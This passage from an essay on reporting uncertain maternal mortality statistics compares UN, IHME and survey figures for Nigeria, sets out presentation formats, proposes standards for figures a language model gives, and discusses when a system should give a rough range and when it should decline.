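Compliance seems uneven. The UN maternal mortality group publishes its equations and assumptions in detail. In 2015 Alkema and colleagues listed errors that their uncertainty intervals left out, as item 13 now requires, but WHO's 2025 methods chapter has no such list, so readers have to work out the omissions.

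IHME's model is harder to check. In 2013, before GATHER existed, Byass and colleagues noted that the source database for its 2010 estimates was not public. AbouZahr and colleagues wrote in 2017 that even skilled analysts with plenty of resources would struggle to reproduce IHME's data adjustments. Organizations that build on the estimates often do worse. For example, DKT's table of maternal deaths averted fails GATHER items 10 and 16.

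GATHER covers reporting, not accuracy, so a producer could meet all 18 items with a bad model. The checklist helps the few people who check estimates. Most other readers, such as those who see the number in a newspaper, won't open the file and depend on what appears next to the number.

### Five ways to print a doubtful number

The table below shows how five kinds of presentation would look for Nigeria and for an invented country without any observations of maternal mortality.

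| Presentation | Nigeria | Country without observations |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 993 (718 to 1,540) | 400 (250 to 640) |
| Grade for data quality | 993, in the color for "surveys only" | 400, in the color for "no data" |
| Provenance label | 993, modeled from surveys, latest 2024 | 400, predicted from income, births and skilled attendance |
| Producers side by side | UN 993, IHME 586 or lower, survey 572 | UN 400, IHME 650 |
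| Blank | Not needed | – |

An interval shows how far off a figure might be, in the same units, and analysts can use it in calculations. But readers can't tell from the two intervals in the table which country had no data. Publishers also tend to drop intervals from their summaries. UNICEF's *Maternal mortality declined by 40 per cent between 2000 and 2023* ends with advice to consider an estimate and its interval together, but its main text gives the global ratio without the interval.

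Readers can take in a color grade at a glance, so it suits maps and long tables. AbouZahr and colleagues think WHO's version falls far short of what users need to interpret a figure. A grade doesn't show how large the error might be, and the color is lost when someone copies the number into a speech. However, *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) found that blurred symbols for high uncertainty lowered people's trust in a map, but that signs of low uncertainty may not. Lower trust is the right response when the data are poor.

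A provenance label is a note on where the number came from. It's the closest of the five to the sample sizes that Vivalt and Coville's participants found easier to use, and it can be kept with the number as text. It doesn't show the size of the error either, so it works best with an interval.

Showing different producers' estimates side by side is the only option that gives readers some idea of structural uncertainty. Readers may assume the true value lies in the middle, or treat two models fitted to the same survey as independent evidence. A short explanation of why the estimates differ reduces both risks.

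A blank cell is the hardest to misread, but people who need a number will find one elsewhere, perhaps by borrowing a neighboring country's or asking a chatbot, and that number may be worse than the modeled one. Producers could leave the country's cell blank and still use the modeled value in the world total, where errors in different countries partly cancel out.

In most tables, a filled-in number seems best shown with an interval and a label stating its origin, plus a second producer's figure if that figure falls outside the interval. A blank makes most sense in tables that track progress, because a modeled trend can't show whether a country without data has improved.

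### What a generated number should carry

A language model that estimates a figure itself can't meet GATHER's requirements for inputs, steps and code, because nobody can list them. It also has only a sentence or two in which to answer. But it can meet a shorter standard with six parts:

- **Measured or predicted.** The answer should make clear whether the figure comes from observations of the population, from a statistical model, or from the language model's own guess. "Estimated" isn't enough, since readers don't notice it.
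- **The last real observation.** A figure for 2025 that depends on a survey from 2012 should carry both dates.
- **The source.** This means the original producer, with a link that the system actually opened. Five websites that repeat the UN's figure count as one source.
- **A range.** It should come with its stated probability, and from the source if the source has one. A language model's own range is likely to be far too narrow.
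- **Disagreement.** If another credible source gives a figure outside the range, the answer should include it and the main reason for the difference.
- **What would change it.** The answer should name the evidence that would settle the matter, such as a new survey. This also shows a funder what to pay for.

Applying these requirements to every number in a conversation would be excessive. Australia's ratio of 3, for example, needs little more than a source and a year. The requirements matter most when the figure is a prediction or when sources disagree.

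### Removing the evidence

A system can state a range for every figure without those ranges reflecting how uncertain the figures are. One way to check is to remove some of the evidence and see whether the ranges widen.

Suppose the regional average predicts a country's ratio with a standard error of 27%, and each survey also has a standard error of 27%. If the errors are independent, combining the regional average with four surveys gives a standard error of about 12%, compared with 19% with one survey and 27% with none. The upper end of the 80% interval should therefore be about 1.4 times the lower end with four surveys, 1.6 times with one, and twice with none. A system that gives the same range in all three cases isn't basing that range on the evidence.

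Statistical models can fail this test too, as IHME's 2010 intervals for diabetes deaths did. Van Buuren's experiment ran a version of it on a language model, whose answers stayed much too consistent as the text was removed.

Removing a single source can rightly narrow a range, for example if that source contradicted all the others, so ranges only have to widen on average over many questions. Hiding a document from a language model doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training, so surveys published after training would make a fairer test. A system that passes may still be wrong, because a range can widen correctly around an inaccurate central figure.

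### When to decline

A system should sometimes decline to give a figure. If someone asks whether a program reduced maternal deaths in a country that hasn't measured them, it should decline because a modeled series can't show the program's effect. It should also decline if it can't search and can't recall the number reliably, or if the question is about a smaller area than any data cover. For example, national surveys find too few maternal deaths to give a reliable ratio for a single Nigerian district.

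Declining too often also leaves users without figures that could help them. A hospital ordering drugs for next year needs some figure, and "probably between 300 and 900" may be enough to choose between a small order and a large one. A reasonable rule is to give a rough range if it would rule out at least one of the user's options, and otherwise to decline. Either way, the system can offer the nearest measured figure, such as the national survey's, and explain what it covers.

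Developers can unintentionally discourage sensible refusals. In the test of Nigerian statistics by Afolabi and colleagues, a refusal counted as an error, so a model could only gain by guessing. A fairer scoring rule would penalize a confident wrong figure more than an admission that the model doesn't know.

### One sentence about Nigeria, rewritten

A typical bare statement would be "Nigeria's maternal mortality ratio is 993 per 100,000 live births." A better answer takes 54 words:

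> Nigeria has no complete count of maternal deaths. The UN's model estimates 993 per 100,000 live births for 2023 (80% interval 718 to 1,540). The latest survey (DHS, 2024) found 572 (95% interval 444 to 699). The gap comes mainly from different estimates of how many women die of any cause, which a full death register would settle.

The first sentence gives the reason for the uncertainty, so that readers don't mistake either figure for a count. It may lower their trust in the numbers, but here that is appropriate. It is also more specific than the vague sentences in the experiments, which gave no reason.

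"The UN's model" shows who produced the number and that it was modeled. The central figure comes first and the range follows in brackets, the format that did best with readers. The brackets also give each range's probability, because the UN uses 80% and the survey 95%. Converting one range to the other's probability would make them easier to compare, but a reader who followed the link wouldn't find the same numbers.

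The years matter because a reader could easily mistake 993 in 2023 and 572 in 2024 for a sudden improvement. The last sentence prevents this by explaining that the difference comes from the number of women's deaths. It also points to the evidence that would resolve the difference.

The answer leaves out IHME's figure, which belongs in a longer version, and the seven-year period behind the survey's 572, which would take another clause to explain. It also leaves out the average of the two figures it gives, 783, because that would imply that their errors are equally large and in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether that is true.

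A journalist with room for only one line could write that between about 570 and 990 women die for every 100,000 births in Nigeria, depending on the source. Someone filling in a funding formula still needs a single number, and should use the one the formula's rules specify and note its source.
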